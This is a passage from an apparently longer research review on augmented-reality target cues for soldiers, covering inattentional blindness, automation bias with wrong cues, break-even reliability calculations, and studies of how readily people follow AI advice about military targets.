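In *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness*, Nicoll (2024) directly tested whether repetition matters. Participants played a video game in which they watched over a scene, like a soldier covering other troops, and clicked on any threats they saw. The software could cue the common threats but never the rare one.

In the first experiment, the rare threat appeared repeatedly, and each participant did half the trials with cues and half without. The cues were always correct. As expected, people got better at finding the cued threats. They also tended to miss more of the rare ones, but not reliably. The cues had a clearer effect on where people looked, with sizeable differences in how much attention they gave to the cued characters. Apparently they could shift a good deal of attention towards the cues and still catch most of what they would have caught without them.

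In the second experiment, each participant saw the rare threat only once. One group had no cues, another had informative cues on the common threats, and a third had uninformative cues. Both groups with cues missed the rare threat more often than the group without cues. The third experiment repeated this design in virtual reality. Informative cues again led to more misses, but people with uninformative cues performed much like people with no cues.

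The group with uninformative cues makes it possible to separate the effect of the cues' advice from the effect of visual clutter. On the flat screen, clutter alone increased misses. In virtual reality it did not, so the extra misses with informative cues probably came from people using the cues. Nicoll concludes that useful cues pull attention towards themselves, and that whether useless ones do harm depends on the setting.

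In these last two experiments, Nicoll recorded eye movements and steady-state visually evoked potentials, which are rhythms in the visual part of the brain that follow the flicker of whatever a person is watching. The rhythm grows stronger when the person attends to the flickering object, even if their eyes are elsewhere. Nicoll's supervisor, Oren Griffiths, explains the need for such a measure in iTnews' *Defence paints up 'looked but didn't see' errors for augmented reality combatants*: "Many of these errors are invisible to eye-gaze". Eye tracking alone can show that a soldier's gaze passed over the doorway, but not whether they noticed the man standing there.

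### Does predictability explain the disagreement?

Put side by side, the experiments seem to follow a simple rule, in which the cost grows as the unmarked target becomes rarer.

| Experiment | How often the uncued target appeared | Effect of cues on other objects |
|---|---|---|
| Gardony and colleagues | About 4 trials in 5 | No clear fall from 87.5% detection |
| Warden, three experiments pooled | 1 trial in 6, or 24 to 32 times per person | About 4.5 points more misses (interval −1 to 10) |
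| Yeh and colleagues | 1 trial in 10, or at least 20 times per person | Detection fell from 72% to 53% |
| Nicoll, experiment 1 | Repeatedly | A trend towards more misses, not reliable |
| Nicoll, experiments 2 and 3 | Once per person | More misses with informative cues |

There is good reason to expect such a rule, because people who have already encountered a target several times keep part of their attention free for the next one. This habit counteracts the cue's pull on their attention, and people who have never encountered the target don't have it.

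The results for the nuclear device don't fit this explanation, however. Every participant encountered the device at least 20 times, had seen it in practice and knew that it mattered most. If repetition were enough to remove the effect, Yeh and colleagues should have found little or none. The difference between one trial in six and one in ten also can't easily explain why their estimate is four times as large as Warden's.

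Part of the gap could be chance. The 95% interval around the 19-point drop, calculated from the test statistic, is roughly 8 to 30 points, which just overlaps with Warden's. A true drop of 8 to 10 points would fit both. The rest may come from the rule that allowed only one report, the difference between tanks and soldiers, or Warden's use of some unreliable cues.

Nicoll's comparison is also confounded. The rare threat recurred in the first experiment but appeared only once in the second. Everyone in the first experiment also spent half of their trials without cues, and so kept practising unaided search, whereas people with cues in the second had them all the time. The greater number of misses could reflect surprise, lack of practice or both.

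Cues probably make people miss unmarked threats in two ways. A cue can end a search too soon, which doesn't depend on surprise and could happen as easily on the twentieth trial as on the first. It can also leave people with too little attention to notice something they weren't watching for, which should be worst the first time the threat appears. An experiment could separate these effects by varying whether the rare target appears once or many times, and whether people must stop after one report or search for a fixed period. If early stopping causes the misses, making everyone keep searching should reduce them, whereas if surprise causes them, repeating the target should.

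A soldier on patrol expects armed men in general, just as the participants expected nuclear devices and explosives. But a soldier on a quiet posting may go months without meeting one, and is then in a situation more like that of Nicoll's participants than that of someone who finds a target every few minutes.

Two recent papers bear on the question without repeating these comparisons. *Inattentional Blindness with Augmented Reality HUDS* (2025), a study on real roads, had drivers carry out tasks on an AR display while events took place around them. Of the 60 events that drivers noticed late or not at all, they missed 42 completely. Cases in which drivers looked directly at an event but still missed it were concentrated in the central field of view, with 29 there and 4 at the edges. At the edges, drivers more often noticed events late than missed them altogether. The display did not mark hazards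 for these drivers, but if cues have the same effect, the windows at the checkpoint, some of them well off to the side, were not the best places to look for it.

The other paper measures how accurately people hit a target, not whether they overlook something else. In *Visual Cue Interactions in AR-Guided Needle Insertion* (2026), novices guided a needle into a model used for practising prostate biopsies. A coloured map on the surface turned greener as their alignment improved. They rated the task as easier with the colours, but finished farther from the centre of the target (*p* = .0096) and no faster. The paper suggests that the colours drew attention away from subtler signs of error, and likens this to attentional tunneling. That is plausible, but precision can suffer for many other reasons. The result is still a reason not to rely on users to report whether a cue has narrowed their attention,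 since these novices found the task easier with the colours even though they were less accurate.

### How many people a surprise requires

A test of real surprise needs large groups, since each person supplies only one observation. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the detection rates without and with cues. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

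*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success. With the rates for the nuclear device, 0.72 and 0.53, this gives

*n* = 7.84 × (0.202 + 0.249) / 0.036, or about 98.

A study with one cued and one uncued group would therefore need about 200 people, and a third group with uninformative cues would bring the total to about 300. Yeh and colleagues could use 16 because each participant encountered the device at least ten times beside a tank and ten times beside a soldier. This repetition made their estimates more precise, but it also meant the device was no longer a surprise.

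Few laboratories can recruit 200 soldiers. The checkpoint study had 40, each for a two-hour session. But a surprise test can be much shorter, since it needs only enough ordinary trials for people to get used to using the cue before the surprise trial. Civilians may also be suitable for testing the basic question, because they and the army personnel showed the same trends in the terrain experiment. Researchers could then check the result with a smaller group of soldiers.

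Planning for a 19-point drop would be optimistic, however, because that figure comes from the design most likely to exaggerate the effect. If cues raise misses from 44% to 54%, the largest increase consistent with Warden's pooled results, each group needs about 390 people. If they raise misses by only 4.5 points, each group needs about 1,900.

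## Testing what people do when the cue is wrong

In most of the experiments on unmarked threats, the cue on the ordinary target was right. Real software also marks the wrong things, and might draw a box around a man carrying a shovel. To measure how often people notice such mistakes, an experimenter has to make the cue wrong on purpose, but rarely enough that people still have a reason to use it.

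### An arrow that points at a lookalike

In a 2023 experiment, Warden and colleagues tested what people do when the cue is wrong. The participants were 56 psychology students wearing augmented reality headsets in a room with 48 toy-block objects. On each trial, a student studied a picture of one object for five seconds and then looked for it. The headset showed an arrow, a minimap, a picture of the object that stayed in view, or no cue. Each student did 12 trials in each of these four conditions.

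For half of the students, the cues were always right. For the other half, each cue was wrong on two of its 12 trials, or 17%. The instructions for these students included a warning, partly in capital letters, that the cues might not be perfectly reliable. On a wrong trial, a lookalike replaced the object the student had studied, and the arrow pointed at the lookalike. It differed from the studied object in two ways, such as colour and shape. The correct response was to select a plain blue object, which meant "not present".

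Students were correct about 65% of the time without any cue. With the arrow, they were correct on 89% of trials when it was right and 13% when it was wrong. With the picture, accuracy fell from 80% when it was right to 43% when it was wrong. When the minimap was wrong, accuracy was nearly the same as with a wrong arrow.

The published article gives students' accuracy when the picture was wrong as 43%, but also states that they correctly chose the blue object on 57% of those trials. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because the article also reports that students overrode wrong cues on 23% of trials across all three kinds of cue, which is the average of 13%, 13% and 43%. If the picture's figure were 57%, the minimap's would have to be about zero.

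Checking the arrow barely helped the students tell whether it was right. They accepted it on about 89% of trials when it was right and on as many as 87% when it was wrong. The second figure could be a little lower, because some students may have rejected the arrow and then chosen a third object. Their sensitivity (*d′*) to whether the arrow was right was only about 0.1, where 0 means that they could not tell at all.

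### Why the picture did less harm

With the arrow, students had to compare each object with their memory of a picture that had disappeared several seconds earlier, whereas a picture that stayed on the display let them compare the two directly. The arrow also gave them a single candidate and a reason to accept it. The picture gave no location, so students had to inspect many objects and decide about each one. Warden and colleagues attribute the picture's smaller loss to this more thorough comparison.

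The response times support them. With the arrow, students took 11 seconds on average when they wrongly accepted the lookalike, about as long as when the arrow was right, and 41 seconds when they correctly rejected it. With the picture, they averaged 38 seconds for wrong answers and 52 for right ones. Since students who chose the lookalike with the picture had usually searched for more than half a minute, many of them probably made an honest mistake about two similar objects.

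Students had good reason not to question the arrow. They had to inspect everything else in the room to be sure the object was absent. Warden and colleagues estimate that inspecting each object takes 0.4 seconds, so the other 47 would take about 19 seconds. Students who rejected the arrow actually spent about 30 seconds more than those who accepted it. The instructions asked them to be fast as well as accurate, and nobody told them when they had made a mistake.

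However, the experiment did not treat the two cues equally. On the wrong trials, the arrow gave false information, while the picture still correctly showed the object the student had to find, even though that object was missing. The 30-point gap between the cues therefore combines the benefit of keeping the evidence in view with the benefit of not receiving bad advice. To separate the two, the experimenters would have needed to show some students a picture of the wrong object, as software might show a soldier the wrong suspect's face.

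Warden and colleagues report only a single unaided figure, not how students without a cue did when the target was absent. The picture trials also help fill this gap. When the target was absent, students with the picture had no false advice and a perfect reminder of what they were looking for, yet they were right only 43% of the time. Students with no cue and no reminder would probably have done no better. If so, the wrong arrow reduced accuracy by at most about 30 percentage points, and the apparent fall of 52 points, from 65% to 13%, exaggerates its effect.

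Warden and colleagues estimate this differently. They assume that students would have made errors on about 30% of the trials with a wrong cue anyway, as they did when they had no cue. They therefore attribute to automation bias about half of the errors with the picture and most of the errors with the arrow and minimap.

The picture protected students but also slowed them down. Students with the picture took about 15 seconds longer than students with the arrow, and were also reliably slower than students with no cue. A cue like this would be of little use to a soldier with a few seconds to decide.

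### How often the arrow can be wrong

An arrow whose errors people almost never catch can still be worth having. Let *r* be the share of trials on which a cue is right, *c* the person's accuracy when it is right, and *w* their accuracy when it is wrong. Their average accuracy is

*rc* + (1 − *r*)*w*.

For the arrow at 83% reliability, this gives 0.83 × 89 + 0.17 × 13, or about 76%. For the picture, it gives about 74%. Both are higher than the 65% students achieved unaided.

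To find the reliability at which a cue stops helping, set this average equal to the unaided accuracy *u* and solve for *r*:

*r* = (*u* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*).

For the arrow, this is (65 − 13) / (89 − 13), or about 68%, and for the picture it is about 59%. The two give equal accuracy at a reliability of about 77%. On these figures, a designer who cared only about accuracy would choose the arrow above 77% reliability, the picture between 59% and 77%, and no cue below 59%.

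In her 2024 dissertation, Warden cites Wickens and Dixon (2007) for a similar general threshold of about 70% accuracy, below which people do worse with an automated aid than without one. But in the formula the threshold depends on *u*, so it should differ from task to task. If students had been right 80% of the time unaided, with the other figures unchanged, the arrow would have needed to be right 88% of the time to be worth using.

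The calculation assumes that people rely on a cue equally however often it is right. People who found the arrow wrong on every third trial would probably follow it less. If they relied on it exactly as much as its reliability justified, they would do at least as well with it as without it, because they could ignore it. The 68% figure therefore applies to people who fail to adjust their reliance. The assumption matters less when the cue is highly reliable. If a 95% reliable arrow made people so complacent that they never caught an error, their average accuracy would fall only from 85.2% to 84.6%.

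The true target was absent when the arrow was wrong, which also affects the result. A fair comparison would give unaided students the same share of trials with no target. If they were right on 43% of those trials and 65% of the others, the arrow would break even at about 56% reliability instead of 68%.

Averages also count all errors as equally bad. At 83% reliability, the arrow reduces errors from 35 to about 24 in every 100 trials, but about 15 of those 24 happen when the arrow is wrong. Most of the remaining errors are therefore ones the person was supposed to catch. On a street, some of them could involve unarmed people whom the software had marked, and an army might reasonably refuse to accept those errors in exchange for a lower total.

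### When the right answer is still in the scene

When software marks the wrong person, the right one is usually nearby. Warden tested this situation in the same three experiments she used to study missed explosives. In the blocks with unreliable cues, each cue was wrong on one trial in six. On those trials it marked a routine object other than the one people were looking for. In the monitor and headset experiments, the target was still in the scene, so people who rejected the cue could go on to find it.

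| Errors in finding the routine object | No cue | Cue right | Cue wrong | Extra errors with a wrong cue, compared with no cue | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide monitor | 13.2% | 2.8% | 24.7% | 11.5 points | 52% |
| AR headset | 24.8% | 3.3% | 51.0% | 26.2 points | 55% |
| Virtual landscape | 47.5% | 13.1% | 57.7% | 10.2 points | 23% |

The last two columns are calculated from Warden's averages. In all three experiments, people with a wrong cue made more errors than people with no cue, so the cue itself misled some of them. The increases are much smaller than the toy-block figures seem to suggest.

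Compared with no cue, wrong cues did by far the most harm in the headset. Warden concludes that automation bias was strongest in the virtual landscape, where the standardised difference between right and wrong cues was largest. But nearly half of the searches there failed even without a cue, so most of the errors with wrong cues would probably have happened anyway.

The layout of the headset experiment probably explains much of this. The headset's view was narrow, and the true target was always about five metres from the wrongly marked object, in a virtual image about six metres across. Anyone who followed the cue was therefore looking away from the target. On the monitor, people could see the whole scene at once. Warden also suggests that people with a narrow view may defer to the cue more because they find it harder to check.

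The break-even figures in the table confirm that there is no universal threshold near 70%. In the virtual landscape, even a cue that was wrong three times out of four would have matched unaided search if people had kept responding to it in the same way, which they surely would not have. That low break-even point reflects how bad unaided search was and is not a suitable standard for buying software.

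Someone who followed every cue in the unreliable blocks would have been wrong on 17% of trials. People did better than that in two of the experiments, where they were wrong on 6.9% of trials with the monitor and 11.2% with the headset. Both error rates were also lower than with no cue. In the virtual landscape, people were wrong on 20.5% of trials, slightly more often than the cue. In the toy-block room, they were wrong on about 24% with the arrow, so they would have done better to follow it every time.

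The difference probably arose because the cue was easier to check in the landscapes. The wrong object in the toy-block room was a deliberate lookalike, while in the landscapes it was just another routine object, and a person who has just studied a picture of a log can easily reject a sheet of metal. People also took longer when the cue was wrong, averaging 5.5 seconds instead of 3.1 on the monitor and 7.0 instead of 4.4 in the headset, which suggests at least some of them noticed a problem.

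How often people accept wrong cues varies a great deal. In an experiment by Yeh and Wickens (2001), cited in Warden, people on a simulated flight over terrain accepted wrongly marked objects as targets 40% of the time. The rate from one task is a poor guide to the rate in another unless the wrong objects are about as hard to tell from the right ones in both.

### Errors from a real detector

In all of these experiments, a script determined when the cue would be wrong, which researchers in human-computer interaction call a Wizard of Oz design. A script can spread errors evenly across objects, whereas real software tends to fail repeatedly on the same kinds of object or in the same poor light. People might learn this pattern and check those cases more carefully. But the software might also fail on the objects that people find hard to identify, and then they would catch few of its errors.

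Raikwar, Mifsud and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Wizard of Oz*, replaced the script with a real object detector, YOLOv5. They divided 53 people into two groups, one with cues that were always accurate and the other with cues that were accurate 88.9% of the time. People also searched without cues for comparison. Participants studied a picture of the target, searched for it, and then accepted or rejected the object that the headset suggested, according to Raikwar's accompanying dissertation, *Cooking Up a Better AR Experience* (2024). The detector used images from a camera mounted on the headset. In training it, the team varied the number of toy-block objects in view, how confusing the backgrounds were and how bright the lighting was.

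Cues could make people faster and more accurate, but people did much worse with imperfect cues than with perfect ones, and wrong cues often misled them. So people follow both a real detector's errors and scripted ones. The gap between the two groups is not itself a measure of automation bias, because even people who used the cues as well as possible would do worse when one cue in nine was wrong.

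None of these searches tested false alarms and misses separately. An arrow that points at the wrong rock is both at once, because the software has marked one object and overlooked another. On a street with several people, the software may mark someone when there is no threat, or mark nothing when there is one. A soldier can check a false box by looking at the man inside it, but has to search the whole scene to catch a miss, which is the work the cue was supposed to save.

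### Do better aids fail worse?

Warden and colleagues' arrow was the best cue when it was right and, along with the minimap, the worst when it was wrong. They connect this to a broader claim, which they attribute to Sebok and Wickens (2017), that the better an aid works when it is right, the worse people do when it fails. Supporters of the claim call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. If the claim is right, every improvement in a soldier's visor would make its remaining errors more dangerous.

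Some effect of this kind is likely when people follow one cue more often than another. If they follow one cue 70% of the time and another 95% of the time, the second will help them more when it is right and mislead them more when it is wrong, even if both cues contain the same information. Following the second cue more often can still be sensible if it is reliable.

Comparisons between displays provide some of the earliest evidence. In *Head Up versus Head Down*, Yeh, Merlo and colleagues (2003) ran two experiments in which people looked for hidden targets while also doing a monitoring task on a helmet display or a handheld one. Participants had to detect each target, identify it and give its compass bearing, according to an earlier conference paper by the same team (Yeh, Wickens and colleagues, 2001, *Head-Up vs. Head-Down*). When the display contained little else, people found cued targets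 better with the helmet, whether the cue was precise or not, because they didn't have to keep looking down. The helmet gave no advantage for uncued targets. When the display also contained irrelevant information, people detected targets less well with the helmet than with the handheld display, and the disadvantage grew with the amount of information they had to inspect.

These results concern clutter more than wrong advice. Warden and colleagues describe a more direct comparison, in which soldiers received cues that were right 85% of the time. The soldiers did better with an arrow on the helmet than with a handheld display when the cue was right, but worse when it marked something that was not a target. Warden and colleagues cite Yeh and Wickens (2001) when they introduce this finding and the 2003 paper when they return to it. They suggest that the more immersive arrow increased automation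 bias. Another possibility is that soldiers using the handheld display took a fresh look at the object because they had to look up and find it themselves.

The toy-block experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears that more useful cues do more harm when they are wrong. Students were faster and more accurate with the arrow than with the minimap when the cues were right, but the two aids did about equal harm when the cues were wrong. If harm grew steadily with usefulness, the minimap should have done less harm than the arrow. Only the picture did less harm, and it still showed the right object on the trials with wrong cues.

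Warden's 2024 experiments tested the claim with more kinds of cue. In the headset, people were fastest with the line leading to the target, taking 3.8 seconds, compared with 5.3 for an arrow giving the general direction and 6.6 for a minimap. But when the cues were wrong, error rates averaged about 47% and did not differ reliably between the three. In the virtual landscape, she compared the line with the arrow and again found no reliable difference in how much a wrong cue hurt performance.

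Those comparisons were weak, however, because each cue was wrong only once for each person. The 95% interval for the difference between the line and the arrow in the virtual landscape ran from 9 points in one direction to 28 in the other, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference large enough to matter.

Pairs of cues provide a more precise test, because Warden could combine data from several pairs and all three experiments. Each pair combined a cue that gave a general direction or an overview with one that marked the exact place. When the cues were right, people were faster and more accurate with pairs than with single cues. On the monitor, for example, they made errors on 1.6% of these trials with pairs and 4.0% with single cues. If the lumberjack effect holds, pairs should also do more harm when they are wrong.

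The separate experiments gave mixed results. On the monitor, people made somewhat more errors with wrong pairs than with wrong single cues, but the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = .16). The headset experiment gave no reliable evidence that wrong pairs did more harm than wrong single cues. In the virtual landscape, pairs helped more than single cues when they were right and hurt more when they were wrong. This pattern was statistically significant (*p* = .008), although Warden's closing discussion describes it as non-significant.

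When Warden pooled all 120 people, wrong pairs led to more errors than wrong single cues (*p* = .02), but the effect was small (*d* = 0.15). The 95% interval for the increase ran from about 1 to 9 percentage points. The cue is wrong on one trial in six, so an increase of 5 points on those trials would add less than one error per 100 trials overall.

The small gain in accuracy from a second cue can disappear when some cues are wrong. In the headset experiment, when the cues were always right, people made errors on 1.6% of trials with pairs and 6.1% with single cues. In the blocks where the cues were sometimes wrong, the two error rates were about the same (*p* = .66), although the second cue still saved time. A designer who tested pairs only with perfect software would expect an improvement in accuracy that soldiers would not see in the field.

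The second cue also may not have caused the extra errors. Warden's average for single cues includes imprecise ones, such as the minimap and the general arrow, but every pair included a precise cue. On the monitor and in the virtual landscape, a precise cue alone worked about as well as a pair. So people may have followed wrong pairs more often because one cue marked an exact object, and a precise cue alone might have misled them just as much.

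On the monitor, where Warden describes the failures in most detail, both cues in a pair always marked the same wrong object, so the second could only make the first seem more convincing. Cues from two independent systems would sometimes have disagreed, which could have prompted people to check. Her experiments did not include such a pair, so the small extra harm she found applies to two cues from the same software marking the same wrong object.

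## Measuring whether trust exceeds what the cue has earned

People can accept a wrong cue without trusting it too much, so counting their errors does not measure their trust. Researchers have to compare how often people think the cue is right with how often it actually is, and separately measure how people use it.

### Low trust and total reliance

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their aims when they are uncertain and vulnerable. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, which they can measure by counting how often people follow a cue when it is right and when it is wrong. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) calls inappropriate reliance "misuse" and the rejection of a system's capabilities "disuse".

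Suppose three soldiers judge the same 100 figures. Software labels each figure hostile or friendly, and is right about 80 of them.

| | Soldier's estimate of how often the software is right | Right labels followed | Wrong labels followed | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier A | 60% | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80 |
| Soldier B | 95% | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 90 |
| Soldier C | 80% | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 |

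Soldier A reports low trust, estimating that the labels are right 60% of the time, but follows every one. This is reasonable if A expects to be right only 55% of the time without the software. Soldier B greatly overestimates the software's accuracy but looks carefully at each figure and catches 14 of the 20 errors. Soldier C estimates the accuracy exactly but follows 80% of the labels regardless of how the figure looks, and so gets fewer right than A, who follows them all.

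Only A and C let most of the software's errors through, although a questionnaire would make B look like the soldier to worry about. A may have had no better option than to follow the software. To tell whether A relied on it too much, an evaluator would need to know how well A judges the same figures without it.

Real people's trust in a system is also a weak guide to how much they depend on it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. When experimenters made a system more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as dependence. A developer who improves a cue and then surveys users about their trust could therefore easily overestimate how much their behaviour has changed.

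Part of the weak correlation could come from the questionnaires. In *Multilevel confirmatory factor analysis reveals two distinct human–automation trust constructs*, Yamani, Long and colleagues (2024) found that existing trust scales captured two different things, so two studies that both report "trust" may not have measured the same attitude.

### What soldiers did when the cue was right less often

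Yeh and Wickens (2000), in *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, tested trust and attention together. Sixteen military personnel searched for camouflaged targets in simulated terrain shown at two levels of detail. Half steered through the terrain themselves, and the other half watched a route someone else had steered. Cues marked some of the targets and were either always right or right 75% of the time.

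Cues helped the soldiers find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones, as in the team's earlier experiment with the nuclear device. When the cues were only 75% reliable, the soldiers found more of the unexpected targets that appeared alongside a cued object. *Display signaling in augmented reality* (2001), the journal article on the experiment, reports that the less reliable cues also helped less with the expected targets.

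The smaller benefit does not show that the soldiers changed how they used the cues, since a cue that is wrong a quarter of the time helps less even if people use it the same way. The unexpected targets are better evidence because the software never marked them. If soldiers found more of them, they had probably shifted some attention away from the cues.

That shift was in the right direction but may have been too small, since by Warden's account soldiers still accepted 40% of the wrongly marked objects. They had evidently checked the marks with partial success, because someone who could not check them would have done best to accept them all. Without a comparison with soldiers who worked without the marks, it is unclear whether they should have caught more.

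Yeh (2000) reports in a doctoral thesis, *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, that neither image realism nor control over the route directly influenced trust in the display. Yeh attributes the effects of realism to targets being harder to see in the more detailed scene. According to the 2001 article, however, greater realism did increase reliance on the cues when they were reliable.

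These findings are compatible. Soldiers who can't see a target well have more reason to use the cue, even if their opinion of it stays the same. The extra reliance was harmless while the cues were right. Greater reliance on reliable cues isn't evidence that realism made soldiers less critical of them. If it had, it should have lowered their response criterion for cued objects, so that they accepted more of the wrong cues too.

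The experiment had 16 participants, so it could have detected only a large effect on trust. The comparison between steering and watching was even less sensitive, with eight people in each group. The finding therefore gives little support to the idea that realistic imagery makes people trust a cue, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect.

### A threat assessment above the box

The cues in that experiment marked places. Future AiTR may also estimate whether the person inside the box is an enemy. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports a test of how soldiers would use such an estimate. The researchers recruited 36 active-duty soldiers and analysed data from 29, excluding the rest for reasons such as discomfort, poor performance and drowsiness.

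The task was a harder version of the 2022 checkpoint, with the uniformed figure now starting 50 or 75 metres away. In one block of trials, the figure had only a box around him. In the other two, the box also came with a threat assessment from 0 (certainly friendly) to 100 (certainly an enemy), shown as either a bar or a row of ten dots. The assessment changed up to ten times a second, and it became more accurate and less uncertain as the figure approached.

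Gardony and colleagues had predicted that the assessments would improve accuracy, but they found little evidence that the assessments affected the overall error rate. The assessments did seem to change the kind of error soldiers made about figures who started far away and wore an unmixed friendly or enemy pattern.

| Distant figures in unmixed camouflage | Box only | Box and dots | Box and bar |
|---|---|---|---|
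| "Enemy" answers that were wrong | 18% | 33% | 39% |
| "Friendly" answers that were wrong | 38% | 37% | 39% |

(The range printed beside the 39% for wrong "enemy" answers does not contain that figure, so one of them is a misprint. The difference that the paper reports between the two kinds of answer fits 39%.)

With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about answering "enemy" and were usually right when they did. Gardony and colleagues attribute this caution to military training in avoiding friendly fire. With either form of assessment, the caution disappeared for distant figures but remained for near ones. The researchers conclude that soldiers trust their own eyes when they can see well and trust the assessment more when they can't.

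A well-calibrated person should rely more on a source when their own evidence is poor, provided that the source is still accurate under those conditions. At 75 metres, a soldier may see little more than a patch of green, and a system that combines several sensors might well do better, so relying on it more could be sensible.

In this experiment, it may not have been. The assessment was least accurate when the figure was far away. Soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average, compared with 15.7 in the earlier version, because they could see their points adding up and knew that a trial might end without warning. In 3.3 seconds a person walking briskly covers five or six metres, so a figure who started at 75 metres would still have been about 70 metres away, and the assessment would hardly have begun to improve.

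If the assessment had been the better source, soldiers who used it should have made fewer errors. For these figures, their "enemy" answers became less accurate and their "friendly" answers stayed about as accurate. About a third of answers across all figures in unmixed camouflage were "enemy". If that share also held for the distant ones, soldiers were wrong about 31% of the time with the box alone, 36% with the dots and 39% with the bar. This looks more like overreliance than good use of a better source.

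However, the evidence is thin. The 95% range for wrong "enemy" answers is 6% to 34% with the box alone and 20% to 47% with the dots, so the true difference could be small. Gardony and colleagues also infer trust from the pattern of errors. They did not measure it with a questionnaire or report how often soldiers' answers matched the assessment. A flickering display that distracted soldiers from the uniform could have produced a similar pattern.

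Two more figures would largely settle the matter: how often the assessment was right at the moment each soldier answered, and how often soldiers agreed with it when it was wrong. Even if soldiers used the assessment well, an army might still object, because a soldier who is less cautious about answering "enemy" will shoot more friendly soldiers, and the army may care more about that than about the total number of errors.

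### Advice after the first answer

Larger experiments have measured how readily people change a judgment about a military target when an AI system disagrees. In the two best-known, one by Holbrook and colleagues and the other by Horowitz and Kahn, participants answered first and then received the advice separately from the picture they were judging, so neither experiment tested an overlay.

Holbrook and colleagues showed people eight greyscale images in succession, each for 650 milliseconds and each with a symbol for enemies or for civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and participants answered again and decided whether to launch a missile. They did this 12 times, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. The robot described itself as fallible,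 but participants didn't know that its advice was random.

| | Experiment 1 (135 people, in person) | Experiment 2 (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Changed their answer when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |

In the second experiment, when the robot contradicted people, their final answers were less accurate than chance. People also reversed their decisions about the missile in 61.9% and 66.7% of the cases in which the robot disagreed. They were more reluctant to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally", which suggests that they took the simulated killing seriously.

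Many participants who changed their answer were not persuaded. In the first experiment, their average confidence was low both before the change (48.9) and after it (48.4). Those who kept their answer had started out more confident, at 66. So participants mostly gave up the answers they were least sure of, which is reasonable when the adviser is competent.

This adviser was not, but participants had few ways to find out. Nobody told them which answers were right. Their only clue was how often the robot disagreed, which was half the time. If a robot that was right 80% of the time had advised people who were right 72% of the time, and the two made their errors independently, they would have disagreed on

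0.72 × 0.20 + 0.28 × 0.80 = 0.37

of the trials. That is between four and five disagreements in 12 trials, compared with six for the random robot. Hardly anyone could notice such a difference. Holbrook and colleagues argue that participants might reasonably have concluded that the robot was faulty, but they would have needed far more trials to do so.

The experiments therefore show overtrust in an untested machine. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, although they were right 65% of the time and the robot only about half the time. The experiments do not show that people keep trusting a machine after seeing it fail, which is the greater danger with a cue that soldiers use every day.

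Trust and reliance did correlate here. People who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to change their answers to match it. But they gave those ratings after the task, so some may have rated the robot highly to justify having followed it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked whether experience with AI makes people better judges of its advice. About 9,000 adults in nine countries each classified ten partly hidden aircraft as belonging to their own military or an adversary's, with seven or ten seconds for each. They then usually received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The experimenters described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and randomised whether the advice was right.

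As people's background in AI increased, the predicted chance that they would switch their answer after AI advice rose from 20% to 25% and then fell to 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot are selective about when they rely on it.

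The upper end of the curve rests on very few people, since only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. People could also switch to a right answer as well as a wrong one, so switching alone doesn't show that they relied too much on the advice. Participants were right only 53% of the time in practice rounds with no time limit, barely better than guessing, so most had little to lose by taking advice. The better evidence that people could tell good advice from bad comes from those who did poorly in practice. Among their switches that either corrected or introduced an error, the share that corrected one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as background in AI increased.

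Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as sex, age and accuracy in practice. The paper's more prominent figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right. Neither attitudes to AI nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice, which again suggests that questionnaires predict behaviour poorly.

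Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' resistance but say they can't prove it. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had used AI. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of practice trials right compared with 52% for the civilians. The analysis adjusts for this, but five practice trials give only a rough measure of skill.

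The paper also reports that both groups rejected right advice on about 45% of trials, but this probably isn't evidence of strong disuse. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only trials on which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, yet their totals of 516 and 1,592 almost exactly match the number of easier trials with any AI advice. In many of these "rejections", people had therefore probably already given the right answer and kept it.

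It is unclear whether an overlaid cue would have more or less influence than this kind of advice. Participants who had already committed to an answer had something to defend. A soldier usually sees the box before forming any view of the figure, and may never reach an independent judgment to defend. But the soldier can look at the figure and the box together for as long as time allows, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants could not look again at the symbol they were trying to remember.

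### Isolating the effect of being in view

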